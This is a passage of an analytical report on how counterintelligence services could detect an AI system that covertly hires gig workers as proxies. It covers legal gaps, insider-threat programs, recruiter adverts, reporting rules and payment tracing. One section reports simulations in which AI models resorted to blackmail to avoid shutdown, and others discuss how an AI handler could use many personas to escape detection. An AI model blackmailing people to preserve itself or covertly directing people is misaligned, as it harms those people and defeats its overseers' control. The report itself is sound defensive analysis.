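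A courier who carries a sealed parcel without knowing that it contains anything illegal has usually committed no serious offence. English and American courts can still convict whoever used the courier, under the doctrine of innocent agency, but only if that person intended the crime. When an AI system devises the errand against its operator's wishes, there may be nobody to convict of the intended crime.

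Prosecutors often use ordinary offences even when a state is involved. RUSI's paper, which draws on a workshop of experts in Warsaw in November 2025, reports that low-level recruits in Russian-linked sabotage often face charges only for the visible act. In its example, prosecutors might charge someone who sets fire to a paint factory near a refinery and a major river with only minor arson. Workshop participants also described Ukrainian recruits who did not know the true nature of their tasks. The paper argues that light penalties fail to deter. Charging only the visible act probably hinders detection as well, because police who can close a vandalism case with a guilty plea have little reason to trace the messages behind it.

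The United States also makes it a crime to act as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §951*, the law has an exception for legal commercial transactions, but it doesn't protect people who agree to act under foreign direction as agents of Cuba or of certain other countries that the president has reported as threats. Many unwitting gig workers seem to fall within the exception, since they believe their work is lawful, and it often is.

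Britain changed its law in 2026 to reduce what prosecutors must prove about a foreign state's involvement. Previously, they had to prove a direct link to a foreign power in every case, according to *The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 explained*, a guide by the law firm Gherson. Ministers can now designate a body involved in hostile state activity, and assisting that body is a crime even for someone who doesn't know about the designation. The first three designations took effect on 17 July. They include the GRU Volunteer Corps, which the British government describes as a network controlled by Russian military intelligence that recruits people online for arson and sabotage (Iran International, 2026).

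Prosecutors must still connect the proxy to the designated body and show that the proxy intended to help it, or knew or ought to have known that their conduct was likely to do so. Ministers cannot designate an individual, and the Home Office's examples of suitable bodies are a foreign intelligence service, a mercenary group and a sabotage network. The new law could help against an AI handler that works for such a network, but not against one with no organization behind it.

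### Whom insider-threat programs cover

An employer can investigate its own staff whether or not a foreign principal is involved. An employee who copies secret files has misused their access whether the request came from a spy, a gang or a chatbot. Insider-threat programs therefore avoid much of the difficulty over who the handler is, but they cover far fewer people.

Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies protect themselves by investigating "applicants, employees, contractors, and other persons with similar associations". In practice, insider-threat programs concentrate on staff cleared for access to secrets, other employees, and contractors whose work gives them access to buildings or systems.

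A courier who leaves a parcel at reception, a freelancer who designs a logo and a gig worker who photographs the gate from the street usually fall outside an organization's insider-threat program. The organization has not vetted them or given them a login, so it has little to compare their behavior with. Their agreement may be with a delivery firm or an online platform. A freelancer with an account on the company's network and a courier with a permanent site pass are borderline cases. The program does cover an employee who takes evening errands through an app, but monitoring their work computer may never detect the errands.

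British guidance places some of the checking on the worker instead. *A guide to the National Security Act 2023 for security professionals* advises its readers to establish who their client is and whether the client is part of a foreign power. A private investigator with a few large clients can reasonably do this. Someone who takes a $10 errand from an anonymous account is much less able to, especially on a platform like RentAHuman, which labeled almost every employer "human".

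### Treating AI systems as insiders

*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) proposes extending counterintelligence to AI systems themselves. Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a US military college, begins with simulations by the AI company Anthropic. In one, a Claude model with access to a fictional company's email threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. Most of the 16 models Anthropic tested in similar setups showed some tendency to blackmail.

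Graves argues that a system with trusted access, some discretion and influence over what analysts see is in an "insider-like position", so an agency should keep checking it the way it checks cleared employees. She doesn't claim that these models are spies. A counterintelligence officer would track which data each system had accessed and which reports it had influenced, and would reassess the system periodically. The agency could also pause the system, copy it and examine its internal activity, none of which it can do to a person.

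The simulations were engineered, and Graves notes that Anthropic has since reported a blackmail rate near zero for one model. Even so, the record-keeping she proposes would be useful if an agency's own AI system began hiring or pressuring people. The agency could see whom the system had contacted, much as AISI reconstructed its agents' actions from transcripts. But the agency can't pause someone else's AI handler or read its records. The proposal also gives investigators no new authority over human recruits. The worker photographing the gate is still not an employee, and investigators still have to establish separately what the worker knew.

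### The objection to wider coverage

Governments could close some of these gaps by loosening the tests, so that services could investigate anyone carrying out tasks for an unknown principal. Civil-liberties critics think the existing tests are already too loose. The Intercept (2014) objected to documents that let American agents spy on US companies "believed to have some relationship with foreign organizations or persons", which could describe any firm with foreign shareholders or employees.

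*The curious section 3 of the new National Security Act*, a post on the legal blog emptycity, makes a similar complaint about Britain's offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service. A person can commit the offence without any contact with the service, and it is enough that they "ought reasonably to know" that their conduct is likely to help it. The post argues that the offence could therefore catch a hobbyist or a journalist who merely publishes information, though it allows that other parts of the law might soften this.

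Surveillance aimed at foreigners can also expose the people they talk to. Section 702 of FISA lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their messages with Americans, which the FBI can then search. If an AI handler messaged hundreds of American gig workers from one foreign account, collection on that account could capture its messages with all of them. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarizes press accounts that the surveillance court objected in March 2026 to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals and records. Section 702 lapsed in June, but the court's order allows collection to continue until March 2027.

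Supporters of wider powers reply that the threat is growing and that oversight limits abuse. The British government's *Impact Assessment Tackling State Threats Bill* cites a 35 percent rise in MI5's state-threat investigations in a year. The Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation reports to Parliament on how the 2023 Act works. In *Foreign Interference* (2024), he accepts that the law operates close to journalism, elections and politics, but warns that foreign agents may pose as journalists or lawyers to exploit those professions' protections. In the United States, the Justice Department's inspector general put the FBI's compliance with the Section 702 search rules at 98.6 percent for the year to April 2025. But auditors can check only the searches that agencies record, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*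 argues that searches made through the disputed filters were not counted.

This reply is a better argument for designating hostile organizations than for dropping the knowledge requirement. Designation leaves workers alone unless they intended to help or had reason to know whom they were helping. Dropping the requirement would make suspects of unwitting workers, and because real proxies are rare, nearly everyone investigated would be innocent. A service can avoid much of this intrusion by first investigating the account that posts the errands, and examining individual workers only when evidence about that account justifies it.

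## Looking for contact with the handler

Before a service can investigate the account behind an errand, it has to find that account. Investigators can look for contact between a proxy and a handler in several ways, but all of them depend on something already known, such as an officer's name or the place where a recruiter advertises.

### Starting from a known officer or account

Following a known officer to his contacts, as in Mulligan's paper-cup example, can also work against officers who recruit online.

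In November 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned everyone working in Parliament that Chinese intelligence was recruiting through LinkedIn. MI5 attributed the approaches to "a specific group of highly active officers" and called their methods typical of China's Ministry of State Security, according to GB News' *China launches 'covert and calculated' effort to recruit British MPs... using LinkedIn*. MI5 seems to have already known the group or its habits and used that knowledge to find the profiles. China's embassy in London called the allegations "pure fabrication", according to PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*.

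MI5 named two profiles, Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. According to Firstpost, Qiu had claimed to represent a Chinese battery company and offered James Price, a former Conservative adviser, a part-time job as a "think tank expert". It isn't clear who was behind the names. MI5 warned that officers use false personas, but The Nightly's *UK spy agency MI5 warns MPs over Chinese recruitment ‘headhunters’ using LinkedIn* describes these two as probably real headhunters working for Chinese officers. Investigators could question a real headhunter, but would have only login records to follow if the persona was false. Either way, once MI5 had published the names, any MP could search their messages for them.

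RUSI describes Russia's shift from officers on the ground to remote recruitment of saboteurs as a response to the expulsion of its diplomats after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. With an AI handler, there may be no officer who ever meets or messages the proxy. In that case, a list of known officers gives investigators nobody to follow. SCSP points out that facial recognition can match an officer's alias to old photographs under his real name, but a software persona has no real name to find.

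Investigators can start from an account with a history of suspicious approaches instead of from an intelligence officer, but they usually need a complaint or an arrested proxy's phone to learn of the account. If a hostile service runs the software, its staff still have to set it up, pay for servers and read the results, so a source inside that service could still hand over a list of accounts.

### Mapping who communicates with whom

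Once investigators have one suspicious account, they can use contact analysis to look for others. They treat each account, phone number or email address as a point, and each message or call as a line between two points. One step from the starting account leads to everyone it contacted, and a second step leads to everyone those people contacted. This only requires knowing who contacted whom and when, not what was said.

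Gig work quickly makes the second step unmanageable. Suppose an account has messaged 300 workers, each of whom has dealt with 50 customers in the past year. Tracing contacts two steps out from the account would then bring in up to 15,000 customers, nearly all of whom hired the workers for ordinary jobs such as assembling furniture or delivering a parcel.

The first step is also less informative. A suspected intelligence officer's number in an office clerk's phone is worth investigating, but a message from an anonymous client usually isn't, because gig workers deal with such clients all the time. A conversation with a chatbot usually isn't either, because many people have them every day. Even a worker who knows that an AI system hired them has learned little about whether the job is hostile.

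There is little public evidence on how well contact analysis finds remote recruiters. RUSI's paper on Russian sabotage recommends that platforms give police the internet addresses, device identifiers and linked cryptocurrency wallets of recruiting accounts, in some cases without a request. RUSI has no results for this proposal. The paper notes that authorities usually identify a handler's payment channels only after arrests, and they probably find many of the messaging accounts the same way.

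One operator can also appear to be many people, as in AISI's hacking exercise. On a contact map, an AI system with dozens of personas might look like dozens of unconnected small employers.

Human recruiters already do this on a smaller scale. On 10 June 2026 the FBI seized 13 websites of fake consulting firms, which the Justice Department says were backed by suspected Chinese agents. The operators used invented people, stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and they denied that any foreign government was involved. Some of the work was careless. One firm's supposed staff had the same names as characters in the 2004 film *Anchorman*, according to *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington.

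An AI handler may make fewer mistakes of that kind, but its personas still leave records that can link them to one another. Each account runs on a server or device, logs in from an internet address, and uses a platform that may keep logs. Software that posts many jobs also tends to repeat itself, as GroundAssist did with its phone errands on RentAHuman. These links can show that accounts share an operator, but not that the operator is hostile, because honest companies also use templates and shared servers.

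The platform can best make such comparisons because it can see all its accounts. An outside investigator sees only what is public and what the platform discloses. This limit matters less when the handler is an embassy officer, because the counterintelligence service can gather much of the evidence by watching him.

### Watching the places where recruiters advertise

A recruiter who wants strangers to apply has to advertise where they will see the adverts, and investigators can read them too. Investigators need to know which channels recruiters use and what a hostile advert looks like, but not the name of an officer or a proxy.

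The best-documented example is Privet Bot ("Hi Bot" in Russian), an account on the messaging app Telegram. Journalists from five news organizations investigated it for *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* (2024), a report published by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP). Adverts for the account appeared at least eight times in a year on Grey Zone, a Telegram channel with 550,000 subscribers and links to the Wagner mercenary group, and also on Facebook and the gaming platform Steam. The adverts invited people living in Europe to join the fight against Ukraine's Western allies, and one presented footage of old industrial accidents as successful sabotage.

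Estonia's internal security service, KAPO, told OCCRP that it monitors recruitment on Telegram and pays special attention to "the active people". It would not discuss Privet Bot. After the journalists sent Telegram their findings in September 2024, Telegram blocked Grey Zone and several smaller channels for app users with EU phone numbers, although people could still open them in a web browser.

Telegram said that no EU authority had ever reported the channels through the official route. Security services may have missed the adverts, or they may have left them up to see who replied. Closer regulation might have led Telegram to look for the channels itself. The company reports 41 million monthly users in the EU, but RUSI cites expert estimates of about 75 million, which would subject it to much stricter rules on managing risks and being audited.

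Fake consultancies advertise on ordinary job sites. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint bulletin about Chinese military intelligence. It named LinkedIn, Indeed and the freelance site Upwork. The Government of Canada's version, *Safeguarding our secrets*, lists warning signs including a generic job description, an "expert" position that requires little experience, a company with no physical address, and payments from accounts with no clear connection to the company.

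These signs help expose a fake consultancy because a real one would normally have an office and a history. They are nearly useless on a gig platform, where many honest jobs are vague, require no experience and come from private individuals. The Canadian list also includes spelling mistakes, but language models make few. The guidance suggests a reverse image search of the recruiter's photograph, but this works only if the picture has appeared online before, so it won't catch a newly generated face.

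Monitoring can still find an AI handler that advertises openly. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every public job post on RentAHuman, which no outsider could do with private Telegram chats. Reading the posts together also helps, because five requests for photographs of the same naval base are more suspicious than one. If the AI system approaches people individually, investigators have no advert to read and depend on the platform or the people who receive the messages.

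### Posing as a recruit

An investigator who has a recruiter's contact address can write to them and pretend to want work. The investigator needs a false identity that can withstand some questioning.

The journalists in the OCCRP investigation invented Valeri Ivanov, a 26-year-old Russian-speaking Estonian who worked part-time as a land surveyor. They gave him a family, hobbies, an account on the Russian social network VKontakte and a fake identity document. In July 2024 "Ivanov" wrote to Privet Bot to ask about earning money. He chose his language and country from automated menus, but after that he seems to have been talking to a person, despite the account's name.

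The recruiter asked Ivanov for his name, birthday, birthplace, location and proof of identity, then about his military experience and whether he had ever killed anyone. The jobs offered included murder and burning military vehicles. The recruiter promised at least $10,000 per mission, paid afterwards in cryptocurrency. As a first step, Ivanov was to practise with a petrol bomb in a forest and send a video. When he asked for the address of a fuel depot, the recruiter told him to suggest targets himself.

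Participants in RUSI's workshop had held similar undercover conversations on Telegram and faced even fewer checks. In several of these conversations, recruiters asked only for a copy of a passport or basic personal details, did not verify what they received, and then offered a list of tasks to choose from.

Investigators learn from these conversations what a recruiter wants, what he offers to pay, and what he asks of applicants. If he keeps applicants' identity documents, investigators who obtained his records could also identify other recruits. An undercover recruit might get payment details before a real recruit commits a crime.

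It's much harder to learn who employs the recruiter. OCCRP showed the Ivanov chat to officials from five security agencies, and four of them said it closely resembled cases in which the Kremlin had recruited saboteurs online. But OCCRP reported no link between Privet Bot and any particular attack. A German security source said that long chains of middlemen make it difficult to attribute recruitment to a specific actor, and that any of the three Russian secret services could be responsible.

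Posing as a recruit should work fairly well against an AI handler that hires strangers, since the method doesn't depend on the handler being human. Software can answer every applicant at any hour, so investigators could send several invented recruits and compare the replies. If apparently unrelated accounts offered them the same unusual task, the match would suggest a common operator, but it wouldn't show whether a machine wrote the replies. A long conversation could be riskier for the investigator, because, as SCSP notes, an AI system can recall earlier exchanges word for word and might notice a contradiction that a busy human recruiter would miss.

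Errands that look innocent are harder to investigate. Privet Bot's operator proposed arson after a short exchange, so a single chat was enough to show what kind of account it was. An AI handler might only ask the undercover applicant to phone a library for its opening hours. Investigators might have to complete many such errands before a purpose emerged, and each one could give a hostile principal something useful.

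### Requiring staff to report foreign contacts

Under US rules, some of a handler's likely targets must report the contact. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3) in 2017. The directive applies to people who have access to classified information or hold sensitive positions, including contractors and consultants.

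Under SEAD 3, these people must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected "foreign intelligence entity". They must also report continuing relationships with known foreign nationals that involve affection, intimacy or personal obligation, and any contact in which they exchange personal information with a foreign national. Limited or casual public contact is exempt. The rule applies equally to contact in person, by phone or over the internet.

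To use reporting rules, investigators need only a list of the people covered, but the employee has to recognise that a contact is foreign or suspect a link to intelligence. The rules can work against a fake consultancy. The Five Eyes bulletin warns that Chinese recruiters claim to be in other countries, but an employee who sends a CV to a supposed consultant in Singapore has still exchanged personal information with an apparent foreign national, which seems to be enough to require a report.

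The wording of SEAD 3 fits an AI handler badly. It defines a foreign national as "any person" who is not a US citizen or national, and a chatbot is hard to describe as a person. If the chatbot's persona claims to be a recruiter in Ohio, the employee doesn't know that a foreigner is involved. The definition of a foreign intelligence entity is broader and includes non-state groups and individuals who gather US information. But the employee still has to suspect that such an entity is involved, and someone who takes on an evening errand for an anonymous customer has little reason to.

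A more useful clause requires staff to report attempts, "regardless of means", to elicit classified or legally protected information, or to entice or blackmail them into disclosing it. This duty depends on the information sought, so it covers a request from a chatbot as well as one from an officer. The report must include the contact's electronic address if the employee has it, which gives investigators a starting point for contact analysis. But the clause wouldn't cover a request to photograph a gate that anyone can see from the road.

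Agency heads can add their own requirements, so they could make staff report all paid online work for anonymous clients. The volume of reports might be a problem. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, a page from the Pentagon's security agency, reports more than a million cleared employees in US industry, at 12,000 facilities. The Pentagon had already acknowledged that individual reports of foreign travel were a challenge for these employees and their security staff.

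The directive also requires people to report certain behaviour by colleagues, such as unexplained wealth. In *ODNI's Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a staff briefing on the rule, ODNI recalls that after several espionage cases, co-workers mentioned unusual behaviour they had not known how to report. An AI handler that never visits or calls the office would give colleagues even less to notice.

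### How recent approaches came to light

Official figures indicate roughly how many approaches recruiters make, but not which methods detect them. In June 2026 the Five Eyes warned of thousands of adverts, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. NDTV Profit's *Five Eyes Sounds Alarm* repeats an earlier estimate by UK intelligence services that recruiters had approached more than 20,000 British people in this way. Neither figure shows how many people replied or passed anything on. The Five Eyes bulletin mentions prosecutions, job losses and revoked clearances among people the agencies identified, but gives no numbers.

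Individual cases are more informative. Late in 2025, someone offered a former senior State Department official money for an assessment of US policy priorities in Venezuela. Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026) reports that the contact claimed to represent a sham consultancy that researchers had already linked to a network of fake Chinese companies. The firm's name was therefore enough to connect the approach to that network. FDD, citing *The New York Times*, describes another case in which a man claiming to be a Singaporean business consultant offered an employee of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party $10,000 for information about the committee's work. Both cases probably became known because the target told someone.

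SEAD 3 generally doesn't cover former officials who no longer do cleared work, so FDD recommends that the government contact them directly about the threat. Governments are also sending broad warnings to people still in service. In November 2025, the US Army's intelligence chief warned more than a million personnel about fake companies and recruiters.

It's less clear how the FBI found the 13 fake consultancies. Its officials thanked private companies and foreign partners but did not explain what first drew attention to the sites. The alleged scheme began in November 2023, about two years and seven months before the seizure. The FBI may have discovered it late, or spent much of that time watching who applied.

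Once a site is seized, investigators can no longer watch it this way, and its operators can start again. FDD reports that in 2024 Russian operatives rebuilt a set of seized fake news sites within 24 hours. An AI handler could probably replace its accounts even faster. Investigators who keep the old wording, images and hosting records are more likely to recognise the replacements.

### One request for photographs, sent three ways

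Someone who wants photographs of a naval base's gate might ask a delivery driver who passes it every day. The request could come from an officer at an embassy, a recruiter on Telegram, or a gig-platform account that an AI handler controls.

| | Embassy officer | Telegram recruiter | Gig-platform account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely starting point | The officer, if the service already suspects him | The recruiter's adverts, or an arrested recruit's phone | A complaint, an arrest, or a pattern across job posts |
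| Records of the request | Call records and surveillance notes | The chat, and login data if Telegram supplies it | The job post, messages and submitted photographs |
| Other people it could lead to | The officer's other contacts | Others who wrote to the recruiter | Applicants and workers on the account's other jobs |
| What the driver can tell investigators | What the officer looks like and what he asked for | The recruiter's username and instructions | What the errand was |
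| What remains hard to find out | What the officer said in private | Who employs the recruiter | Who or what wanted the photographs, and why |

A counterintelligence service can be watching the officer before he speaks to the driver, even if he leaves little in writing. An investigator who sees the Telegram recruiter's advert can apply for the same job the next day.

The gig-platform account leaves the fullest written record, but hardly anyone has a reason to read it. The driver sees a $10 errand and has nothing to report. If three accounts each order a photograph of the gate at a different time of day, three drivers may take the jobs without knowing about each other, and a police officer who stops one of them will learn about only one photograph. The platform could notice that the three accounts use the same server and nearly the same wording. It could then give investigators a list of every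 other place those accounts have ordered photographs of.

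## Following the payments

Whoever ordered the three photographs of the gate also had to pay the drivers, and payments leave records that investigators can search years later. Investigators can check whether a person has more money than their job explains, a method that helped catch Aldrich Ames. They can also trace a suspicious transfer back to its source. Tracing is better suited to small remote payments, but somebody has to notice a transfer first.

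### Unexplained wealth and the Ames case

Ames took home $336,164 from the CIA between April 1985, when he first sold secrets to the KGB, and November 1993. Over the same period he spent at least $1,397,300, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). The difference is about $1.06 million, or more than $120,000 a year. His largest expenses were a $540,000 house in Arlington, Virginia, which he bought with cash, and $455,000 in credit card payments.

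Colleagues noticed Ames's spending years before anyone acted on it. In Rome, where he worked from 1986 to 1989, one officer considered it "blatantly excessive", and a security officer raised it with the senior CIA officer there. Nobody put it in his file, because Ames had let people believe that his wife, Rosario, came from a rich Colombian family. In November 1989 a colleague who knew that her family was not rich reported him to the CIA's Counterintelligence Center. This colleague also knew that the agency had lost a string of Soviet sources in 1985 and 1986 whom Ames would have known about.

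A single investigator took the case and found no record of a mortgage on the house. In January 1990 the Treasury supplied records of three large cash transactions: deposits of $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986, and an exchange of Italian lira for $22,107. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody else worked on the case during that time. The investigator spent most of the rest of the year on other leads.

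In April 1991 a background check found more colleagues who doubted that Ames's salary could pay for his way of life, but the security officer who assessed the results saw no counterintelligence concern. Ames passed a polygraph test the same month, on the second attempt. In July a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, based on very limited information, that Rosario's family was well off. By the autumn the inquiry had stopped.

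The investigators had some reason for caution. In 1988 they had received a similar tip that another employee in Ames's division was spending far more than their salary. After a year's work they learned that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. The inquiry had occupied the only investigator assigned to the lost sources.

In 1992 a joint CIA and FBI team used a legal power to obtain Ames's records from banks and credit card companies. In 1990 the CIA's Office of Security had not known that it could ask any institution other than the credit union. The records showed about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash deposits that his salary didn't explain. The team matched many of the deposits to Ames's meetings with Chuvakhin, a Soviet embassy official. Until then, the CIA's inspector general pointed out, family wealth or even emerald smuggling could have explained the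 money. The FBI arrested Ames in February 1994, four years and three months after the tip.

The bank records became strong evidence only when investigators could compare them with a list of meetings. An AI handler holds no meetings, so the nearest equivalent is a gig platform's record of when a worker delivered a task and when the money arrived.

Asking people to declare their own finances would not have exposed Ames. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that he left his extra income off his tax returns every year and did not disclose five foreign bank accounts.

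Unexplained wealth is a poor way to detect the people an AI handler is most likely to hire. Someone who did one $25 errand a week for a hidden principal would earn $1,300 a year, about one percent of the annual gap in Ames's finances. Even an employer who knew the person's exact salary would see nothing odd. A full-time gig worker may not have a steady income to compare the money with.

### How banks report suspicions

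The Treasury records on Ames came from a rule that requires American banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they suspect anything. The CIA didn't ask about the 1985 deposit until about four years later, so the report alone achieved nothing. Ames kept many later deposits below the limit. After a meeting with the KGB in Caracas in October 1992, he made 12 deposits totalling $86,700. Banks now treat a run of deposits like this as a warning sign in itself.

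A bank uses judgment, rather than a fixed sum, to decide whether to file a suspicious-activity report. It first establishes who the customer is and roughly what income to expect. Software then compares each payment with the customer's usual behavior, known patterns of fraud, and lists of people under sanctions. An employee reviews each alert the software raises and either closes it or sends a report to the country's financial intelligence unit, which collects such reports for the police and other agencies. The bank must not tell the customer that it has filed a report.

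Licensed cryptocurrency exchanges in the United States, Britain and the European Union have similar duties. The duties of gig platforms vary. A platform that collects money from clients and passes it to workers often hires a licensed payment company, which does the monitoring. A site that only introduces people to each other may have no duty to report anything.

American rules generally require a report only when a suspicious transaction exceeds a few thousand dollars. Britain sets no minimum, but a British bank needs a reason to be suspicious, and $10 for a photograph doesn't provide one, because the worker receives many similar payments and the job sounds plausible. The platform usually pays workers in its own name, so the worker's bank sees only a transfer from a familiar company. If three drivers photograph the same gate and use three different banks, no bank can see that the jobs are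 connected, though the platform might.

### Small payments for sabotage

Russian sabotage offers the best evidence on how a hidden principal pays people it has never met. For its 2026 paper, RUSI collected prices from the Warsaw workshop and interviews with companies that trace cryptocurrency. Recruiters on messaging apps offered a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera, and up to $10,000 for the most serious crimes, such as murder. Workshop participants put typical payments between a few hundred and a few thousand euros. One participant said recruiters often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they pay people in Western Europe.

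Money seems to matter more to these recruits than to the American spies in Herbig's database, many of whom took no money. A former Polish intelligence officer told RUSI that financial gain was the main motive in about 95 percent of recruitment cases in Poland. This is one person's estimate of why people agreed, not of what they received, and several saboteurs got nothing. In Lithuania, the 18-year-old convicted of setting fire to an IKEA store in 2024 had expected €10,000 but received a used car.

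Cryptocurrency was the most common means of payment. Bitcoin and similar currencies record every transfer on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. The ledger identifies senders and recipients by wallet address, a string of characters with no name attached. An investigator who has one address can follow its money backward and forward, but needs outside information to learn who controls each wallet. That information often comes from an exchange that checked a customer's passport, or from a phone that police seize during an arrest.

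In 2024 a recruiter paid Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager, roughly $600 in Bitcoin for reconnaissance tasks in Poland. Analysts traced the money to a mining pool, in which thousands of people combine their computing power to maintain the Bitcoin ledger and share the new coins they earn. Because the pool mixes everyone's contributions, analysts could not tell from the ledger which participant had supplied Pavan's money. The recruiter is believed to have worked for the FSB, Russia's security service, but the payment trail did not establish this.

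The payment trail was more useful at Pavan's end. He was staying in Denmark and had to travel to Poland, which reportedly has more than 200 cryptocurrency exchange desks, to turn the Bitcoin into cash. That put him at a specific desk, where investigators might find a witness or camera footage even if the desk kept no customer records.

In RUSI's other case, the trail didn't end in a pool. Three saboteurs in Europe each received about $1,000 in Tether, a cryptocurrency designed to hold the value of a dollar, from the same wallet. Analysts traced the money from that wallet back to one source, probably a broker in Ukraine who exchanges cash for cryptocurrency. A participant from the tracing industry attributed the operation to the GRU, Russian military intelligence.

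None of the three payments would look suspicious to a bank or an exchange. But once police arrest one recruit and find the wallet used to pay him, they can look for other people paid from it, including people who have not yet carried out an attack. RUSI thinks a broker's repeated use of the same wallet could let investigators identify saboteurs in real time, if they get the information early enough.

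But brokers have honest customers too. Suppose a broker's wallet paid 2,000 people in a year and three of them were saboteurs. The other 99.85 percent would be innocent. Investigators would have to narrow the list of recipients with other facts, such as a payment that arrived just after a fire in the recipient's town. A wallet that paid only a handful of people would be a much stronger lead.

The tracing was also fairly easy in both cases because nobody had used services that disguise where cryptocurrency comes from. RUSI reports only these two traces in detail and gives no figure for how often tracing finds a saboteur police did not already know about. Some of RUSI's information comes from firms that sell tracing and so have an interest in its success. The cases show that tracing can connect known recruits, but not yet that it prevents attacks.

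### Why tracing usually starts late

The obstacles RUSI describes explain why tracing tends to follow an arrest. Tracing companies can see patterns among wallets but rarely know which owners the police suspect. The police often cannot see those patterns, and the two sides have no standard way to share information. Cross-border requests take much longer than the transfers they concern, and some detectives expect financial analysis to slow a case down. Investigators who read only a few languages can also miss recruiters and money changers who advertise in others.

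Payment tracing is weakest at the informal desks that turn cryptocurrency into cash. Many require little or no identification, and workshop participants had seen people change tens of thousands of dollars in daylight without anyone checking who they were. One participant knew of 15 operators on a single street in Toronto. To map the desks, an investigator has to visit each one and record the wallet it uses, and that record becomes useless when the desk changes wallets.

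RUSI recommends that regulators enforce basic identity checks at these desks and require them to use fixed or auditable wallet identifiers. It also wants faster procedures for freezing wallets, joint teams of financial and security analysts, and financial inquiries that begin on the first day of a sabotage investigation. Fixed identifiers would probably help most against an AI handler, because the person changing the money is still human. They would not help detect a worker who is paid ordinary wages through a platform and never visits a desk.

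### What the hunt for money mules shows

Police and banks already search for large numbers of people whom strangers recruit online to move stolen money. These money mules often receive the money into their own bank account and pass it on for a commission, though some carry cash. Barclays' *How to protect yourself against the wave of scams* (2024) distinguishes unwitting mules, who don't realise they are doing anything illegal, from those who suspect a crime but continue because they need the money. A Barclays specialist put the unwitting group at around a third of confirmed cases.

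A case in Latvia looks much like recruitment by an AI handler, although police attribute it to an organised criminal group. On 14 October 2026, police detained a courier born in 1959 who had collected cash from fraud victims and delivered it to addresses he received by phone or message. He told them he had accepted a job at a foreign company, according to Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026). He had never met his employer and communicated with them only remotely. If his account is true, he could not have told investigators whether a person or a program was sending the instructions.

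The European Money Mule Action is a joint operation, usually annual, in which police forces and banks across Europe and beyond look for money mules and their recruiters. The table combines results from the European Banking Federation (2020, 2021), *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022), and *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*, which covers 2023. The last column shows the number of mules per recruiter.

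| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests | Mules per recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4,031 | 227 | 422 | 18 |
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | 57 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | 39 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | 23 |

Over the four years, investigators identified 41,896 mules and 1,247 recruiters, or about 34 mules for every recruiter. Banks can find mules from transaction records because mules hold the accounts that the stolen money passes through, but a recruiter may never appear in those records. The ratio therefore doesn't show how many mules a typical recruiter manages. It also more than tripled in one year and then fell, probably more because of how investigators ran each operation than because of changes in what the criminals did.

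The figures show that finding thousands of recruited people doesn't necessarily lead to the people directing them. An AI system that ran hundreds of proxies at once could widen the gap between the number of recruits found and the number of handlers found. A police force might then arrest dozens of people without knowing whether it was dealing with one handler or twenty.

Some investigations reach the organisers by starting elsewhere. Spanish police began with signs of money laundering in 19 companies, uncovered a network with at least 800 bank accounts and 67 mules, and arrested four people, according to SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026). In another Spanish case, police arrested 12 suspects after a two-year investigation and treated 55 recruited Ukrainian women as victims, according to The Brussels Times' *Spain arrests dozen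 suspects in scheme abusing Ukrainian refugee women*. That group used software to automate its betting, but its members still accompanied the women to Spain and while they opened bank accounts, which left evidence that an entirely remote handler would not have left.

It is hard to tell from British figures whether detection is improving. *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026), by Cifas, a fraud prevention service whose members share case records, counts more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, 57 percent of them involving people under 30. That total is 69 percent higher than in the first half of 2025, but the 2025 figure was low because filings had dropped by 17 percent. Analysts quoted in Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* attributed that drop to new guidance on vulnerable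 customers, not to less crime.

The annual total supports that caution. Biometric Update's *Identity fraud makes up over half of record UK incidents in 2025* reports more than 22,000 mule cases for 2025, the year Cifas introduced a separate category for them. The 69 percent rise implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of that year and therefore about 14,300 in the second. If the counts are comparable, early 2026 had slightly fewer cases than the six months before it. Cifas gives no figure for recruiters.

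Banks can detect mules because the money moves unusually. RUSI's *Following the Fraud*, which analyses Lloyds Bank data on known mules, found that stolen money sometimes stays in an account for 15 minutes or less. Mules sent 57 percent of onward transfers through Faster Payments, Britain's system for near-instant transfers, and a single firm received a fifth of these by value. A bank can look for accounts that receive large sums and empty immediately, but it has to act within minutes.

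A driver who earns $10 for a photograph spends the money on petrol, whereas a money mule passes it on. The tools that catch money mules would therefore work against an AI handler that hired people to move money, but not against one that hired them to take pictures or make phone calls.

### Wages, third parties and unpaid help

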